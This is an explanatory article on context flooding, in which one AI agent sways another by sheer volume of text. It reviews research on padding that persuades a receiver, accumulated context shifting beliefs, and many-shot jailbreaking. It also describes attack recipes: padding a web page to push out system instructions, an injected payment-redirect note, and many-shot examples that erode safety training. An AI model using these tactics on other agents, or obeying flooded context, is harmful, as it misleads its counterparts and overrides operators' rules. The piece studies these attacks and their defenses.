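# Context flooding as a persuasion tactic between AI agents

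## What it means for one AI agent to fill another's context

In context flooding, one AI agent, the sender, gives another, the receiver, so much text that the amount itself changes what the receiver believes or does, regardless of the content's merit. (A change in belief here means only that the receiver answers differently when asked.) The tactic can work because an agent decides from what its language model learned in training and from the text in its context, and other agents can write much of that text. They do so when they negotiate prices, delegate tasks or post to shared message boards.

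### Tokens, context and the harness

Language models read text in tokens, which are on average shorter than an English word. Their average length depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. AI Toolbox, a site for users of Anthropic's Claude models, quotes the company's figure of 555,000 English words per million tokens for the current tokenizer. The older tokenizer fitted about 750,000 words into a million tokens.

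A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, and the context window is the most it can hold. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, nearly everything counts toward that limit: the developer's instructions, every message in the conversation, documents, images, tool descriptions, tool results, and the output the model is writing. Current Claude models hold a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

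The model doesn't assemble this text itself. That is the job of the harness, the software around the model that builds its context, runs its tools and stores its memory. Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, took apart the harnesses of 12 widely used agents and described their basic loop in two steps. In round $i$ the model reads the context $C_i$ and picks some tool calls $T_i$. The harness then runs those calls in the outside environment $E$ and adds all or part of what comes back:

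$$C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i; E)$$

In this simple form the context only grows. Whatever an outsider gets into the results of round 3 is still there in round 30.

The harness also gives each piece of text a role. OpenAI uses five, which Li and colleagues list from most to least trusted: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Anthropic and Google use four, with slightly different names. The system message usually holds the rules an agent should follow throughout a task. The user message holds a request, and a tool message holds something the agent fetched, such as a web page or a file. Developers train their models to follow the text with the more trusted role when two pieces conflict.

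### One message, from sender to receiver

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets one agent message another through a tool named SendMessage. If an agent uses it to report that a software library has changed, the receiver gets only the text the sending model wrote, "never the sender's conversation history or files", according to Anthropic's documentation. The receiver can't see how the sender arrived at the claim unless the sender includes that in the message.

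The receiving harness can then deliver a message from a separate session, hold it until a person approves, or drop it, according to Anthropic. It can also limit message size. Blake Crosley's *Cross-Session Messaging in Claude Code*, a blog post that tracks the release notes, records a version that began to refuse oversized messages up front. Agents that work as a team receive messages automatically, without having to request them. The harness identifies the message to the receiver as coming from another Claude session and not from the user, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*.

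A message stays in the receiving agent's context after delivery. If a 1,000-token message arrives at the start of a 50-turn task, it is part of the model's input on all 50 turns, even though the sender wrote it only once.

Text leaves an agent's context through compaction, which saves space by summarizing or deleting older parts. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a process in which Claude itself writes the summary. A developer can request a summary at a chosen moment or set a token count that triggers one, and can keep the most recent turns word for word. OpenAI offers a similar service, but its compacted item is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so an operator can't read it to check what was kept. A sender that writes at length can trigger compaction sooner and supply most of the text being compacted, and the resulting summary can omit rules as easily as less important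 text.

### Who writes the text

How much of another agent's context a sender controls depends on how the two interact. In a negotiation, the agents take turns, and each one's context contains its instructions, its own offers and everything the other side has written. Each agent chooses how long its own messages are but can't edit the other's. If a buyer's agent makes offers of 50 tokens and the seller's agent replies with 1,000, the seller's agent writes 95% of the conversation.

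A delegation chain is a series of agents in which each passes work, results or summaries to the next. A small example is Claude Code, where a main agent can start subagents for particular jobs. An ordinary subagent begins without the main agent's conversation. According to Anthropic, the main agent passes it a single text prompt and gets back only its final message, so the main agent never sees the files and pages behind the report. Claude Code scans the report for imitations of its own control tags, markers that fake a new conversational turn, and mentions of permission settings. Depending on what it finds, it inserts a backslash or adds a warning line at the top, but it never removes or rewords anything. The scan also doesn't limit the report's length.

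Text posted to a shared message board or pipeline enters many agents' contexts at once. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a common "floor" where agents exchange messages while a convener agent manages the turns. Anyone who plants an instruction there can affect every agent that relies on the altered context. The shared floor also lets agents check each other's contributions, but it multiplies the effect of flooding. If 20 agents read a 1,000-token post, it takes up 20,000 tokens of context across the group. Claude Code's teams make this a little harder because an agent has to send a separate message to each teammate to reach them all.

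### Three ways that amount could matter

The most direct possibility is persuasion. A receiver might treat length as a sign of support and find a claim more convincing with six pages of commentary than in a single sentence, even though the commentary adds no evidence. At least one experiment found an effect of this kind with meaningless padding.

Flooding could also crowd out the receiver's standing instructions. In the crudest version the instructions physically disappear. *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) sets this out as a recipe for a malicious web page: harmless text, then padding, then the malicious part, with enough padding that

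$$|T_{\text{system}}| + |T_{\text{user}}| + |T_{\text{page}}| > C_{\text{max}}$$

Here the terms on the left are the lengths of the system instructions, the user's instructions and the page, and $C_{\text{max}}$ is the size of the window. The recipe works only if an overfull agent cuts off its oldest text. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can manage the window this way, on a "first in, first out" basis. But Anthropic's API returns an error when the input is too long, so the attack would stall the agent rather than make it disobey. A subtler version leaves the instructions in place, but the model follows them less reliably because there is so much else to read. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the general problem that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows.

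The third route is imitation. A language model continues the text in its context, so if that text contains a hundred exchanges in which an agent approves a payment without checking the invoice, the most likely continuation may be another approval without a check. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) catalogues 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. None of the 38 is called flooding. The nearest match is "context window pollution", an example in the entry on agents whose plans drift. The term means filling the context with examples that make bad behavior look normal.

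These routes call for different tests. To isolate persuasion, an experimenter can hold the argument fixed and vary only the padding around it. Crowding out should also weaken compliance with rules unrelated to the sender's message, such as an instruction to answer in French. A pattern effect should shrink when the experimenter replaces the examples with unrelated text of equal length. A long message may work by more than one route, and an experimenter who finds only that more text produces more compliance can't tell which routes were involved.

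### Neighboring attacks and a loose vocabulary

Context flooding needs no command anywhere in the text. A seller's agent could, for example, send forty pages of true but irrelevant market data. Prompt injection, the better-known danger, depends on text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction, and that text can be very short. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, to which an attacker has added a note telling the agent to send the same amount to a second account as a service charge. The note is barely a dozen words long, and the attack would not exist without it.

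Persuasion by flooding overlaps somewhat with injection. A flood can end with an instruction, as it does in the web-page recipe. Weng and colleagues tested eight kinds of injection, and one of them, "reasoning injection", gives the agent evidence or criteria for weighing its options, which is closer to persuasion than to command. They also list messages from other agents among the ways an injection can reach an agent.

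Denial of service aims instead to exhaust resources. *DoS Via Prompt Flooding*, a glossary entry by the security company PurpleSec, uses "flooding" in this sense and cites an older attack in which crafted inputs made Microsoft's translation service up to 6,000 times slower. Shen and colleagues have a separate entry for denial of service, with "denial of wallet" as the variant that runs up the victim's bill. The same long message could do both. It counts as context flooding if it changes the receiver's answer or action, and as denial of service if it only makes the receiver slow, expensive or unavailable.

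"Context flooding" has no settled definition, and most who use the term are security companies describing attacks on chatbots. SecureLayer7 uses it for a long input that buries the safety rules, and treats many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the context with examples of a model complying, as a related technique. FlowHunt's *Context Window Manipulation* uses "context stuffing" and "context flooding" interchangeably. Zealynx's *Context-Window Saturation* requires the text to be highly relevant as well as plentiful, which would exclude padding. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has no equivalent entry, and its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers any manipulation of an agent's context, regardless of length. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* uses the word "flood" without referring to an attack, recommending a subagent when a side task would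 fill the main conversation with logs and search results.

These glossaries show how people use the term, not whether the tactic works. They also mostly describe crowding out. Dealings between agents need the wider definition, because a counterpart in a negotiation may want to make a bad offer look good without wanting to break a safety rule.

### A share of the text is not a share of the influence

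Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and then receives 40 messages of 1,000 tokens each. Leaving out the agent's own replies, its context is now 42,000 tokens long, and the instructions make up 2,000/42,000 of it, or about 5%. In general, with $I$ tokens of instructions and $n$ messages of $m$ tokens, the share is

$$\frac{I}{I + nm}$$

The instructions' share of the context falls fastest at first, to half after two messages and 17% after ten. The sender controls how fast it falls by choosing how long each message is. Forty messages of 100 tokens would have left the instructions at a third of the context.

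At this point, everything is still in the context, including the full instructions. The 42,000 tokens fill about 4% of a million-token window, far below the 200,000-token threshold for compaction in OpenAI's sample code.

The weight that the instructions carry can differ from 5%, because a model producing a token gives some earlier tokens far more weight than others, depending on their content and position and on the model's training. FlowHunt is right that this attention is uneven, but goes too far in writing that models have no inherent mechanism for treating instructions from different sources differently. Training on roles teaches models to prefer the system message, though it doesn't guarantee that they will follow it.

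Evidence on short texts supports the same conclusion. Before Weng and colleagues added their defense, attacks succeeded in 28.8% of the 320 samples they had built, even though injected notes like the one in the electricity bill were a tiny part of what the agents read.

Flooding a model's context can also fail to change its behavior. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) tests a "context flooding attack" on a model that gives less weight to older context. That weighting is an obvious weak spot, and the model has a shield that exempts the system prompt from it. The test injected more than 3,200 tokens of false updates, such as claims that the rules were disabled, and made dangerous requests, including one about explosives. The model's answers stayed safe even with the shield off. The paper concludes that the safety rules are stored in both the prompt and the model's weights, and that the flood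 affects only the copy in the prompt.

That explanation is plausible, but it limits how far the result generalizes. The flood was less than a tenth as long as the 40 messages in the example above. Developers also deliberately train their models to refuse to help with explosives, whereas the ceiling price a company gives its purchasing agent is only in the agent's context.

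## An experiment in which meaningless padding persuaded

The most direct evidence that length alone can persuade an agent comes from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which language models argued for wrong answers. A message convinced its receiver more often when it had a few hundred tokens of added filler, and the filler worked nearly as well as the sender's actual reasoning. But the result comes from a single pair of small models, and newer models seem to react to padding quite differently.

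### Models, questions and prompts

The paper mainly tests whether reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, are more persuasive when they show that working to another agent. The researchers used seven models: OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tencent's Hunyuan-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, and 7 or 8 billion is small.) Three of them can run with reasoning on or off, which made ten configurations to pair as sender and receiver.

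The factual questions came from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. The researchers moved the right answer to option A in every question and had the sender argue for D. They kept only the questions the receiver got right on its own, so any switch to D was a mistake. For opinions, they used 1,000 claims from two collections, PersuasionBench and Perspectrum, and recorded whether the receiver supported each claim, opposed it or stayed neutral. The sender then pushed for a shift of one step, such as from support to neutral, but never for a full reversal.

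On factual questions, the researchers told the sender to treat the wrong answer as correct: "Assume it is completely true, explain why the answer makes sense". They then pasted its message into a transcript for the receiver. The transcript described an experiment with several participants, gave the question and its options, and showed the message as coming from "Participant1". It ended with the receiver's turn and an instruction to reply with only one capital letter. The receiver couldn't ask a question or check a source, and unless it was a reasoning model, it had no room to think before answering.

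The main measure is the persuasion rate, the share of trials in which the receiver adopts the answer the sender argues for:

$$\text{persuasion rate} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of trials, and $s_k$ is 1 if the receiver ends trial $k$ with the sender's answer and 0 if it doesn't. If a receiver starts with 1,000 right answers and switches 463 of them to D, the persuasion rate is 46.3%. Switches to B or C don't count as persuasion.

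### Swapping the reasoning for filler

On factual questions, including the sender's reasoning in the message raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 percentage points. To find out why, the researchers replaced the reasoning with other text but kept the sender's final argument for D. They tested this on one pair, with Hunyuan-7B as sender and Qwen2.5-7B as receiver.

| Text in place of the reasoning | Persuasion rate | Change from no reasoning (points) |
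|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% | – |
| Hunyuan's own reasoning | 65.8% | +19.5 |
| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% | +16.0 |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% | +15.3 |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% | +24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% | −13.9 |

Gibberish made of random tokens had almost the same effect as padding tokens, the blank markers that software normally uses to make several inputs equally long. The random tokens came from the ordinary vocabulary, with special markers excluded, so the receiver is unlikely to have been reacting to some quirk of the padding marker.

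The message was less persuasive with Gemini's reasoning than with no reasoning. The researchers didn't match the length of that reasoning to Hunyuan's. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning. That seems plausible, since a model told to defend a wrong answer may well mention the right one in its reasoning. Gemini was also 8.7 points less persuasive as a sender with its reasoning switched on, even when the receiver couldn't see that reasoning.

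### Why 16.0 points out of 19.5 don't settle the cause

Padding produced 82% of the gain that real reasoning did, but effects of similar size can have different causes. When the receiver saw no reasoning, it kept its own answer on about 54 of every 100 questions. Padding could have changed its answer on 16 of those, and reasoning on a different 19 or 20. The averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, so they don't establish that length accounts for 82% of reasoning's effect.

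The content of the reasoning may also have had opposing effects. Reasoning that defends a wrong answer can contain both good arguments and doubts, which would partly cancel out. The net effect of content could therefore be small even if the separate effects were large. Gemini's reasoning suggests how large. If its length also added around 16 points, its content must have taken away about 30.

Zhao and colleagues don't report the reverse test, which would shorten the reasoning while keeping its arguments. If a 40-token summary of Hunyuan's reasoning persuaded as often as the full version, which averaged 362 tokens, then reasoning wouldn't need length to work, whatever padding can do by itself. Their result does show that, for this pair, length without content is enough to change many answers. This matters most for context flooding, because a sender can exploit the effect without knowing why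 real reasoning persuades.

"Persuasion" may also be the wrong word for what padding does. The filler might make D look better supported. Or, because it sits between the question and the receiver's answer, it might make the receiver attend less to the question, which leaves D as the only answer anyone in the transcript has argued for. This second effect is closer to crowding out. Putting the same filler in the organizer's part of the transcript would help distinguish the two explanations, since the receiver would then not credit the sender for it.

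### Controls for length and repetition

In an appendix, the researchers set the length of the added text themselves. The persuasion rate rose at every step:

| Added text | 20 tokens | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 47.0% | 49.9% | 52.5% | 55.6% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Random tokens | 54.7% | 57.3% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3% | 64.9% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 75.3% | 77.1% |

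This is good causal evidence that length matters to this receiver, because the padding differed only in length. The effect of each added token shrank as the padding grew. Going from 20 to 200 padding tokens added 8.6 points, or almost 5 points per 100 tokens, while going from 500 to 1,000 added 2.4 points, or about half a point per 100.

Length explains only part of the effect, though. Adding 20 random tokens to the message with no reasoning raised the rate by 8.4 points, more than half the increase from full-length random tokens. Using 20 tokens of the conclusion instead raised it to 62.3%, the same rate as full-length padding. A sender that can choose its words would do better to restate its claim than to send blanks.

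Another control held the total at 362 tokens and varied how often the conclusion appeared in it, from one to ten times, with padding in the remaining space. A single appearance gave a persuasion rate of 73% to 74%, whether it came at the start, in the middle or at the end. Further repetitions never added as much as two points, and in some positions ten appearances did slightly worse than one. Zhao and colleagues call repetition a causal driver of persuasion. Their own numbers suggest that one clear restatement did most of the work, and that saying it again hardly mattered. (This concerns one speaker repeating itself. The same claim from several speakers could have a different effect.)

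The researchers also varied the token limit on the sender's argument itself. Longer arguments usually persuaded more often, though not with every increase in the limit. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length, since a sender with more room can also make more points.

### What the receiver attended to

To see which parts of a message mattered, Zhao and colleagues measured how Qwen2.5-7B spread its attention over the text. In one example, as the model answered, each token of the conclusion received 0.63% of the attention in the final layer, while each token of the explanation received 0.03%. When the researchers masked the conclusion so that the model couldn't use it, but left the explanation, the receiver was no longer persuaded.

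This fits the finding about restatement, but it is weak evidence. High attention to a token doesn't prove that the token caused the answer. Masking the conclusion can also remove the letter D from the message, and a receiver that doesn't know which option the sender favors is unlikely to choose it. The paper lists both problems among its limitations. The analysis also doesn't explain why padding works, since padding contains no conclusion to attend to.

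### Receivers that reason first

Reasoning gave receivers some protection. On factual questions, turning on the receiver's reasoning lowered the persuasion rate by an average of 3.4 points when the sender's reasoning was hidden, and by 10.4 points when the message included the sender's reasoning and so was longer. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step also helped slightly.

The results for opinions are less clear. In a supplementary test, the receiver rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far it then moved toward the sender's position, as a fraction of the initial distance. A receiver that moves from 3 to 4 when the sender wants 5 scores 0.5. When Qwen2.5-7B was the sender, Hunyuan scored 0.53 with reasoning on and 0.87 with it off, and the paper cites this difference as evidence of resistance. But the gap was much smaller when Hunyuan itself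 was the sender, with scores of 0.86 against 0.90 in one comparison and 0.87 against 0.90 in another. With DeepSeek-R1, both scores were 0.79.

### The defensive prompt and its cost

The paper proposes a defense called adversarial argument detection, which needs no retraining. The receiver is prompted to identify anything misleading, incorrect or irrelevant in the other participant's message and explain why it should be ignored. It must then choose an answer based on the question and its own knowledge, and give the letter of that answer on the last line. This lowered the persuasion rate for every receiver tested.

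It's hard to tell how much of that comes from the warning, because the new prompt also drops the rule that the receiver may write only one letter. The receiver now reasons before it answers, which gives some protection by itself. The sender in this test was always Llama-3-8B, which doesn't write separate reasoning, so the defense faced only ordinary arguments. We can't tell from this experiment how well it would work against padding.

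A bigger problem is that the test can't measure the harm the defense does. In every factual trial the receiver started out right and the sender was wrong, so a receiver that ignored all messages would have scored perfectly. Real agents often need to change their beliefs. If one coding agent correctly tells another that a library has changed, a receiver that looks for faults in the message and trusts its own outdated knowledge will write broken code. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can prevent useful changes of belief and that a sender that adapts to it may get around it, but they measured neither effect. A fair test would add trials in which the sender is right and the receiver is wrong, and count the corrections the receiver rejects.

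### How far the result carries

One reason for caution is that the right answer was always A and the sender's answer always D, and language models can favor certain option letters. When the researchers swapped the positions, the differences between models kept their pattern but the persuasion rates changed. A fixed preference for D can't explain why padding persuaded more often than no padding, since D was the target in both cases. It could still inflate the effect if padding makes the receiver less sure of the question and so more likely to default to D.

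A single-turn test can also underestimate or overestimate how easily a model is persuaded in longer exchanges. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide 15 real appeal cases on which the judges had split, then showed each model an argument of up to 300 words for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when the argument came in a fresh prompt, but in 55% when it came as a reply to the model's own earlier decision. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 17% to 11%. These figures are for the higher of two reasoning settings.

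The most serious limit is probably the choice of receiver. All the padding tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model of the kind one would most expect filler to sway. In the same legal cases, an argument in a fresh prompt changed the decisions of Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7% to 11% of trials and those of the small Qwen3-8B in 72% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar spread, with Llama-3-8B changing only 8.2% of DeepSeek-R1's factual answers when it argued with that model directly. Small models are also more easily swayed by other irrelevant cues. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that a sender's higher status influenced Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B more than Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-5.

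### Length bias in newer models

No one appears to have replicated the padding experiment on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models as judges, in which a model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some of these studies test whether padding an answer changes the verdict.

In the most recent study, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) got results that point the opposite way from Zhao and colleagues'. They had language models judge answers to 500 mathematics and science questions, each with a clear answer and a less clear one that reached the same result. They padded one of the two with relevant but redundant sentences and told the models to ignore length. When they padded the clearer answer, all five of the 2026 models chose it less often, by 10 to 19 percentage points. GPT-6.1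 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 75%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, chose either answer more often when it was padded. One of the five newer models, Qwen3.8-27B, is from the same family as the receiver in the padding experiment.

Judging an answer is different from being persuaded by one, however. These judges had a rival answer for comparison and an explicit warning about length, while Qwen2.5-7B received one message and no warning. Marking down a wordy explanation of something true is also easier than resisting a wordy argument for something false. Still, the result makes it doubtful that language models in general inherently prefer longer text.

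Results for models from 2024 and 2025 are mixed and seem to depend heavily on the method. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, stretched 50 answers to nearly three times their length and scored each judge from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to 1 (always prefers the longer). Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. But Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no link between length and verdict in any of 21 judges, including these four, with all correlations below 0.011.

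The results probably differ because Norman and colleagues compared ordinary answers, which vary in quality as well as length, while Soumik added filler on purpose. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of judging instructions and switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Soumik's method is closer to what a flooding agent would do, so a low correlation on ordinary answers is weak evidence that a model would ignore padding.

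Reward models, which score answers while another model is in training, show the same split. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), researchers had found by 2023 that reward models can learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that whether longer answers are favored now depends on the reward model. Its tests paired a right and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, with one much wordier than the other. A reward model built on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, picked the right answer 84% of the time when it was the wordier one and 50% when it was the more concise one. A newer reward model built on Llama picked the right answer 56% of the time when it was wordier and 81% when it was more concise.

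Sending more arguments, rather than more words, has a similarly uneven effect. In the legal cases of Suttle and Lillis, two sides argued under the same 300-word limit. When one side made more separate points, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on favored it 59% of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so 43% to 45% of the time. For 12 of the 20 judge configurations, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign the number of points, and the senders that made more points also differed in other ways. But they suggest that a sender would need to know which model it was writing to in order to predict whether making more points would help.

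## How influence grows with the amount of text

The padding experiment varied the length of a single message. In longer interactions between agents, most of the accumulated text is real arguments and documents. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much models' beliefs changed after up to ten rounds of discussion or up to 80,000 tokens of reading. More text often led to larger changes, but some kinds of change leveled off early, and the design can't fully separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of the arguments in it.

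### Asking the same question before and after

In each test, a model answered a question with nothing else in its context, did a task that filled the context, and then answered the question again. To measure stated belief, the researchers had the model pick one of two opposing statements or rate its agreement from 0 to 100. To measure behavior, they gave it a scenario in which acting meant taking a side, and GPT-5-mini judged which side the model took.

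The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 borderline safety requests, chosen because models tended to disagree about them. In the debates, two models defended opposite answers however they liked. In the persuasion tests, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts and data ("information") or appealing to empathy. The table gives the share of answers that changed.

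| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behavior | Information: stated belief | Information: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 changed its stated belief more than twice as often as Claude 4 Sonnet, but the two changed their behavior about equally often. The choice of persuasion technique affected what the models said. GPT-5's stated beliefs changed in 60.8% of cases when the sender appealed to values and 72.7% when it supplied information. However, a statistical test on GPT-5 and Claude found no effect of technique on behavior.

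GPT-5 and Claude seem to have argued with each other, since the researchers prepared one set of dilemmas for the closed models and another for the open ones. If so, the 54.7% depends on how persuasive Claude is as well as how easily GPT-5 is swayed. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety requests, which made it more likely to convince its partner that the requests were harmful. Some of GPT-5's shift was therefore probably toward caution, which an operator might welcome.

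### Why stated beliefs moved first

Geng and colleagues also varied the persuasion from two to ten rounds, using GPT-5 and Claude. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation grew. The researchers suggest that a longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to adapt its actions, and that actions depend on the task's demands and safety constraints as well as on belief.

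Stated beliefs probably stopped shifting because the first few rounds changed the answers that the sender's arguments could change, and later rounds added little that was new. Claude hadn't simply run out of answers to change, since nearly three quarters were still unchanged when the shift leveled off.

The two measures also involve different tasks. In one dilemma, a city must decide whether artists may perform in a square without permits for loudspeakers and projections. The stated-belief question is almost the same one the models have just been debating. The behavior question makes the model a city official and lets it write its own decision. In the paper's example, the model allowed the show with a decibel cap, marshals, early hours and a power to cut the sound, and the judge counted that as siding with the artists. A model that has changed its mind can still add conditions until its decision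 resembles the old one, and further rounds may lead it to loosen them. Behavior would then change later than stated belief, but nobody has tested this.

Each extra round adds words, new arguments and more of the receiver's own replies, which may include concessions. An experimenter could isolate the effect of the amount of text by having the sender repeat its opening argument for ten rounds and comparing the result with ten rounds of new arguments.

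### Reading up to 80,000 tokens

In the reading tests, models had no opponent. They read long extracts from conservative or progressive publications, summarized them, and answered 51 questions on political issues such as gun control and rent control. In a separate research task, the model searched the web for material on the same publications.

| Model | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behavior | Research: stated belief | Research: behavior |
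|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

For every model, reading changed stated beliefs more than research did. Geng and colleagues point out that the research agents tended to keep short excerpts and summaries, so less of the original text reached their context.

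Behavior here meant tool use. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and approves or denies each applicant with a tool call. It denied a French business traveler whose documents were missing. The judge counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, though an official with no political views might have made the same decision.

The behavior figures also hardly depend on how much the model read. GPT-5's figure is 10.1% after reading and 9.9% after research, and Gemini's is 25.6% and 23.6%. The figures would look like this if much of the change came from models choosing differently on a second run. A baseline in which each model does the task twice with nothing in between would settle whether it did. Without one, the tool-use results are weak evidence that reading changed what the models did.

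To study the effect of length, the researchers gave four closed models 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens from four texts. With the conservative pair, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and *The Conservative Mind*, reading more text generally changed more answers. With the progressive pair, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* and *Development as Freedom*, any change came early, and further reading changed few other answers.

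The likely reason is the models' starting positions. GPT-5 gave the conservative answer to only 21.6% of the questions before reading anything, so there were few answers left for a progressive book to change. Across all publications, its answers moved 7.2 points in the conservative direction after conservative reading, but only 1.4 points in the progressive direction after progressive reading. Grok 4 began at 41.3% conservative and showed the reverse pattern, moving 2.2 points after conservative reading and 15.2 after progressive reading. This supports the explanation, though the books' content may also have mattered. *Mandate for Leadership* covers the US government agency by agency, so more pages bring more policies, whereas a history of the public sphere contains little about gun control at any length.

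In another test, Geng and colleagues found the sentences most closely related to each political question, then either blanked them out or gave the model only those sentences. Blanking out 200 of them made no consistent difference. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after conservative reading, the same share as with the full text. This test used only ten questions, which can't have been typical, since Grok's overall figure was 27.2%. The researchers conclude that the broad framing of a long text matters more than specific information in it.

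Their results for Grok suggest otherwise. It also changed 90% of its answers when given only the 50 most relevant sentences from the conservative texts, and 76.7% when given only ten. Ten well-chosen sentences had most of the effect of the whole text, so a sender that could pick them would have little need to flood. Blanking out 200 sentences would also leave most of a long book intact, because 80,000 words is about 4,000 sentences at 20 words each.

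### Many examples of one behavior

The best evidence that influence grows steadily with the amount of text comes from many-shot prompting, which fills a context with examples for the model to imitate. Each example, usually a question with its answer, is a "shot". The method works because language models can learn a task from examples in their context without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. For instance, a list of English words with their French translations is enough to make a model translate the next English word.

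In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used long prompts to elicit behavior that developers had trained models to avoid. They wrote long invented dialogues in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, and put a new request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On questions that test for malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to elicit these traits from all five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

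The effect followed a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful response after $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many requests. The left side is large when the response is unlikely and falls toward zero as the response becomes certain. $C$ sets the model's initial resistance, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly examples reduce it. $K$ is the resistance that remains no matter how many examples the sender adds.

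Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C = 4$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0.1$, and that the response is a single word:

| Examples ($n$) | $C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$ | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.10 | 2% |
| 4 | 2.10 | 12% |
| 16 | 1.10 | 33% |
| 64 | 0.60 | 55% |
| 256 | 0.35 | 70% |

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the part of the resistance that can be worn down. Going from 4 examples to 16, the 12 more examples add 21 points, while going from 64 to 256, the 192 more add about 16. Each example adds less than the one before, as each token of padding did, but the sender keeps gaining as long as it has room for more.

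Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the work, calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. The attack is therefore hard to remove, because a model that couldn't pick up patterns from its context would be much less useful.

The variety of examples mattered as well as the number. Examples about discrimination alone didn't make the model help with deception, but examples from every category except deception did. More examples don't always increase the influence. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that bad financial advice influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro most at two to eight examples and less in longer contexts, where refusals became more common.

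### Raising the starting point or flattening the slope

The power law gives a way to judge defenses. In the invented case, doubling $C$ to 8 means that a sender needs 64 examples instead of 16 to have the same effect. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.25, with $C$ unchanged, means that the sender needs 256. If $\alpha$ were zero, the number of examples wouldn't matter. A defense that only raises $C$ delays the problem until context windows are long enough to hold the extra examples.

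In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that neither ordinary safety training nor training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples changed $\alpha$ much. Changing the prompt worked better. Against an attack with 205 examples, adding warnings before and after the text cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while putting examples of refusals at the front cut it only to 54%.

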